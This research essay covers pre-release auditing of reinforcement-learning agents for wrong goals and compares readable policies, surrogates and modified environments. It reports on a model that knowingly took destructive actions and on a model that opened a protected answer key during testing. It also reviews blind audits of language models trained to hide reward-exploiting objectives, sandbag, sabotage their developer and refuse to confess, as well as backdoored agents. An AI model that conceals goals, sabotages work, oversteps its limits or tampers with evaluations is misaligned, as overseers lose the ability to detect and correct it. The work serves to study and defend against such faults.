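| Reading a tree that is itself the agent | The whole policy | The intended goal, and which features go together in the task | Yes, as in Pong | Reading time, and often a weaker agent | Accepting a harmful rule that looks sensible |
| Reading a surrogate | The agent's actions in many states | The same, plus a list of named features | Sometimes, if the surrogate uses the same cue as the agent | Low to fit, then reading time | Blaming a cue the agent doesn't use, or missing one it does |
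| Modified environments | Ability to run the agent | Which feature to change, and how | Only with a large library of changes | Low per test, high to build | Mistaking incompetence for a wrong goal |
| Preference tests | Ability to run the agent | The features that might matter | Yes, among those features | Many runs per agent | Missing a cue that isn't on the list |
| Prediction from training history | None, but test results from many similar agents | The training history and the features | Only a pattern that similar agents share | High at first, then very low | Missing differences between random seeds |
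| Search for high regret | Ability to run the agent in a simulator | A reward that is correct in unusual levels | Probably, if the simulator can produce a revealing level | High | Underestimating the best possible return |
| Looking inside the network | All weights and internal activity | So far, the fault itself | Nobody has shown this yet | Very high | Taking a partial explanation for a full one |
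| Rewriting the problem | Answers only | Which changes should make no difference | Only one that the rewriting disrupts | Low | Missing a shortcut that survives the rewriting |

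## What would have to be shown before such an audit could decide a release?

To decide a release based on an audit, a developer needs to know how often the audit misses faulty agents and how often it flags sound ones. Nobody has yet measured this for readable policies. The closest evidence comes from blind audits, in which researchers plant a fault in a model and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it.

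### Blind audits so far

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the hidden objective. With only four teams, that result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The teams also had no models without a hidden objective to examine, so the exercise did not measure how often they would wrongly report one.

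A game in which teams search a model for a hidden goal can't be replayed with people who already know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes repeating one such game with AI agents in place of the human teams. The agents could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. They found the hidden goal in 13% of runs, or 42% when another program pooled the findings of many agents working in parallel. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agents, so these figures may overstate how well the agents would do on other models.

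Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 56 language models. They trained each model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and then trained it not to confess. An AI investigator tried 16 times with each set of tools to find each model's hidden behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text. On the hardest group of models, its success rate averaged 22.2% across tools.

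These results conflict with the earlier ones. Anthropic had found that interpretability tools were key to solving the hidden-objective game. In *AuditBench*, the best tools needed no access to the model's internals, and on the models trained more strongly against confessing, tools that used the internals did worse on average than plain chat. An audit can apparently do well on one kind of planted fault and badly on another. Sheshadri and colleagues also counted an attempt as a success if any of ten guesses was right, and all 56 models had a fault, so the test measures misses but not false alarms.

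Two other blind audits did include sound models, and their results were very different. The first, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), used two language models that hid their abilities in tests and three sound ones with harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had caught one faulty model, missed the other and flagged all three sound ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, they classified two of the five correctly, up from one.

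For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's own work and added two sound ones. A researcher who does this job in Anthropic's real pre-release audits classified all five correctly within two hours, using about 2,100 test transcripts an automated auditor had generated. The automated auditor alone flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually detected the sabotage in individual transcripts, but it lost the evidence when it summarised thousands of them.

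Much of the difference probably comes from how hard the faults were to see. Taylor and colleagues' models came from a team that was trying to fool the auditors, while Treutlein and colleagues did not train their saboteurs to hide. A game-playing agent with a misgeneralized goal isn't trying to hide its goal either, which is encouraging. But one of the saboteurs wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal, and a Pong agent produces no written reasoning for auditors to read.

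### Blind tests of reinforcement learning agents

The largest blind tests of trained agents looked for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on a programme of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. In one test, agents had to cross a small grid without stepping into lava, much as in DistShift. The faulty agents headed into the lava if they saw five lava squares arranged in a cross. Teams submitted detection programs, which ran on a government server that kept the test agents secret.

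The measure was the ROC-AUC, the chance that a program gives a randomly chosen faulty agent a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen sound one. Random scoring would give 0.5. The average ROC-AUC was 0.989 for 296 agents in the lava task, 0.947 for 48 agents in a memory task and 0.950 for 80 agents in a simulated driving task. These averages include only programs that passed a quality threshold.

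The figures are high, but the programs were built to detect backdoors, which are a different fault. The evaluators had planted each backdoor by reversing the reward whenever the trigger appeared, and this may leave clearer traces in a network than a shortcut does. The programs also analysed the networks automatically, without anyone reading a policy. In the memory task, they classified 94.9% of cases correctly when an agent's average reward was below 0.915 and 85.4% when it was higher. This lower accuracy on better-performing agents is a bad sign for audits before release, because developers release their most capable agents.

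Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of human readers in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained Ms. Pac-Man agents on four rewards: for eating dots, for eating energy pills and ghosts, for surviving, and for dying quickly. A hundred people then saw an explanation of an agent's decision and chose which of the four goals the agent had. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

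| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent acting in a similar situation | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the rewards it expects | 34.9% |
| Description of its next action | 28.7% |
| Map of the parts of the screen that influenced it | 22.5% |

People were often overconfident, and their ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy. None of the explanations was a readable policy, but researchers could cheaply repeat the study with decision trees, since each participant received £5. The participants' task would still be easier than an audit, because they would choose from four listed goals and an auditor has no such list.

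### The missing experiment

To test readable policies in the same way, researchers would need many agents, some with a wrong goal and some without, across a range of tasks. They could produce the faulty ones by training in levels where a shortcut always works, as in CoinRun, and the sound ones by training in varied levels. Agents trained the same way but with different random seeds can learn different goals, so the researchers would have to label each finished agent by its behaviour in modified environments that the auditors never see.

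Some of the sound agents in the test should look suspicious, such as a Pong agent that watches the opponent to aim past it. These agents would play the same role as the double negatives in Taylor and colleagues' models. Without them, an auditor could get a perfect score by flagging every policy that uses an odd feature. Some tasks should also be new to the auditors, since anyone who has read about Pong will look for the opponent's paddle.

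Different groups of auditors would then get the same agents and the same number of hours. One group would read trees that choose the agents' actions, another would read surrogates, a third would run the agents in environments it modifies, and a fourth would only watch recordings. The fourth group is necessary because watching an agent might work as well as reading its rules, given that video was the best explanation in the Ms. Pac-Man study.

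Each auditor would give a probability that the agent is faulty and name the cue the agent wrongly relies on. Taylor and colleagues used a similar standard. To win, their auditors had to give each faulty model at least a 90% probability of being faulty and each sound model at most 50%, and support every accusation with evidence that a referee found clear enough. Naming the cue matters because an auditor who flags a faulty agent for the wrong reason was lucky and will probably miss the next one.

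AI auditors could also take part, and unlike people they could audit the same agent many times with no memory of earlier audits. But their results would not show how well people read policies, because AI auditors make some mistakes that people don't. Anthropic's AI auditors, for example, struggled to keep track of long investigations.

### Reading the results

Suppose, for illustration, that the experiment covers 200 agents, of which 20 have a wrong goal, and that the auditors who read trees reach these verdicts:

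| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Sound | 36 | 144 | 180 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

The audit flags 50 of the 200 agents, but only 14 of those 50 (28%) are faulty. Of the 150 agents that pass, 6 (4%) are faulty, compared with 10% of all the agents before the audit. So the audit catches most of the faulty agents, but a developer who scrapped every flagged agent would throw away 36 good ones.

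The developer can reduce this waste by testing each flagged agent in a modified environment. If the tests confirm all 14 faulty agents and clear 32 of the 36 sound ones, the developer holds back 18 agents, of which 14 (78%) are faulty. But the 182 released agents still include 6 faulty ones, because agents that passed the audit get no follow-up tests.

These rates would be uncertain. If auditors missed six of 20 faulty agents, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. Researchers would do better to plant faults in half of the agents, without telling the auditors the proportion. If auditors then missed 30 of 100 faulty agents, the range would narrow to between 21% and 40%. The researchers could then calculate what share of flags would be correct at the fault rate a developer expects in practice.

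An audit that has never missed a fault may simply have had few chances to. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of catching n faults in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that n successes leave open at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%, so

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Faults caught | Highest miss rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 78% |
| 3 of 3 | 63% |
| 10 of 10 | 26% |
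| 30 of 30 | 10% |
| 59 of 59 | 5% |

Pong and DistShift belong in the first row at best, and the three saboteurs that Treutlein and colleagues' auditor caught belong in the second. To show that an audit misses at most 5% of faults, auditors would need to catch 59 out of 59, or 92 out of 93 if they missed one.

The trials also have to be independent. If 59 Pong agents all follow the opponent's paddle, an auditor who finds the fault in one can easily find it in the rest, so the audit has found only one fault. The result would also apply only to faults like the planted ones. Distinguishing a method that catches 80% of faults from one that catches 70% would take even more agents, roughly 290 faulty ones for each method, although giving different auditors the same agents could reduce this. Training that many is feasible for small games, where an agent can take under a minute to train, but anything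 larger would take much more computation.

### An audit in steps

The experiment can only test a procedure that auditors follow in the same way each time. Based on the errors that researchers have found so far, a reasonable procedure would be:

1. The designers write down the intended goal, what a good policy must respond to and what it should ignore. They do this before anyone has seen the policy, so that a plausible rule can't influence the list.
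2. The auditor trains a readable policy that will act as the agent, or fits a surrogate to the final version of the network.
3. For a surrogate, the auditor reports fidelity on ordinary states and, separately, on altered states in which cues that usually occur together don't.
4. Two people read the whole policy independently and compare it with the designers' list.
5. They write down each suspicious cue with a prediction, such as "if the opponent's paddle stops, the agent will stop level with it".
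6. A tester runs the agent itself in a modified environment for each cue. If the agent is a network, the tester must run the network, not the surrogate.
7. The developer holds the agent back if a test confirms a prediction, and drops the suspicion if the agent still does what its designers intended.

The predictions help distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence, because a Pong agent that merely plays badly is unlikely to put its paddle exactly where the readers predicted.

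If the readers find nothing suspicious, the procedure ends at the fourth step, and the developer learns very little from that result until someone measures how often readers miss a misgeneralized goal.

### Letting the rules choose the tests

A program can do part of this work. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel et al., IJCAI 2025) describes a method that extracts short rules from 600 recorded runs of a trained network. Each rule describes when the agent takes or avoids an action, and the method keeps only rules that were right at least 90% of the time and applied in at least 1% of cases. A typical rule is to go south if there is food to the south (Lopez-Miguel, Tappler and Bartocci, *Testing and Improving RL Policies via Rule Learning*, slides, 2026).

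A person then tells the program which symmetries the game has. In Pac-Man, a good rule should still hold after a quarter turn, so the program adds the matching rules for north, east and west. It forces the agent to obey all four rules and compares its average score over 250 games with its usual score. If the score is significantly higher, the agent has a weakness, because it has learned to act well in one situation but not in symmetric ones. *ORCAID*, the method for copying agents into rules, tests suspected weaknesses in a similar way.

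On six Pac-Man levels, 8% to 16% of these evaluations revealed a weakness, compared with at most 4% for randomly generated rules. On five driving tasks, the range was 5% to 16%, but random rules revealed weaknesses more often on three of them, reaching 24% on one. The 5% rate may be due to chance, since a 5% significance threshold can let through up to one useless rule in 20. The method also requires a fairly large amount of testing. Each Pac-Man agent had about 85 to 120 rule sets on average, so testing one agent took over 20,000 games.

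The weaknesses that Tappler and colleagues explain in detail are clumsy moves, such as agents sometimes trying to walk into a wall when there was no food in that direction. Whether the method would find a wrong goal depends on the levels. If it extracted the rule "if the coin is to the right, go right" from the CoinRun agent, the mirror image would be "if the coin is to the left, go left". That rule never applies in ordinary levels, so enforcing it would change nothing. In levels with the coin moved, it would raise the score and expose the fault. Ordinary games are enough in Pac-Man because there is food on every side. The auditor therefore doesn't have to guess which rule to test, but someone still has to build the modified environment if training never separated the cues.

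### Raising alarms and clearing agents

Developers can use an audit only to raise alarms or also to clear agents, and these uses require very different evidence. If the audit only raises alarms, the developer runs all the usual tests whatever the readers conclude. A false alarm then leads to one more test, and a miss leaves the developer no worse off than without the audit. If the audit can clear an agent, the developer skips other tests or releases the agent because of it, so every miss reaches users.

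To justify using audits to raise alarms, researchers only have to show that reading the policy finds some faults that other methods miss, without too much extra work. The experiment should therefore record which faults each group finds as well as how many. Suppose modified environments catch 12 of the 20 faulty agents and reading catches 14, with 11 caught by both. Reading then finds 3 faulty agents that the modified environments miss. If it also raises 36 false alarms, the developer runs 12 unnecessary tests for each extra fault found, which is acceptable if a test takes minutes and the fault is dangerous.

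Before an audit could clear an agent for release, researchers would have to measure how often such audits miss a misgeneralized goal on similar tasks, and find that they rarely do. Auditing a surrogate is a poor way to clear an agent, because the surrogate can leave out a shortcut that the network uses. It is better to audit a tree that chooses the agent's actions itself, provided that the tree is small enough to read in full and its inputs are reliable. Formally verifying such a tree could also make the developer less dependent on the people reading it.

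### What developers do now

Some developers already audit language models before release, mostly by testing their behaviour. Anthropic has done so for several Claude models, beginning with Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Its 2026 alignment assessment of Claude Mythos 5 also used interpretability. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and analysis of its internals indicated that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. This is evidence about particular actions, but it doesn't give an auditor a rule for when the model will take them.

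The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 320 automated audits of each model, 20 in each of 16 scenarios. Another AI model grades the results, and the developers drop audits in which the tested model seems to suspect a test. They report how often the model attempted or carried out a clear violation. These figures need careful reading, because the one form of evaluation tampering they recorded was the model opening a protected answer key after it had worked out its answers, and it did not change those answers afterward.

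IARPA's final report on its backdoor programme recommends that an AI red team or a certification body rigorously test models before organisations use them in critical systems. It also recommends careful data sourcing, filters and continuous monitoring. The recommendations in its executive summary do not include readable policies. But a certification body would be well placed to run the missing experiment, because it could keep a collection of faulty and sound agents secret, as the government server did for the programme's detection tests.
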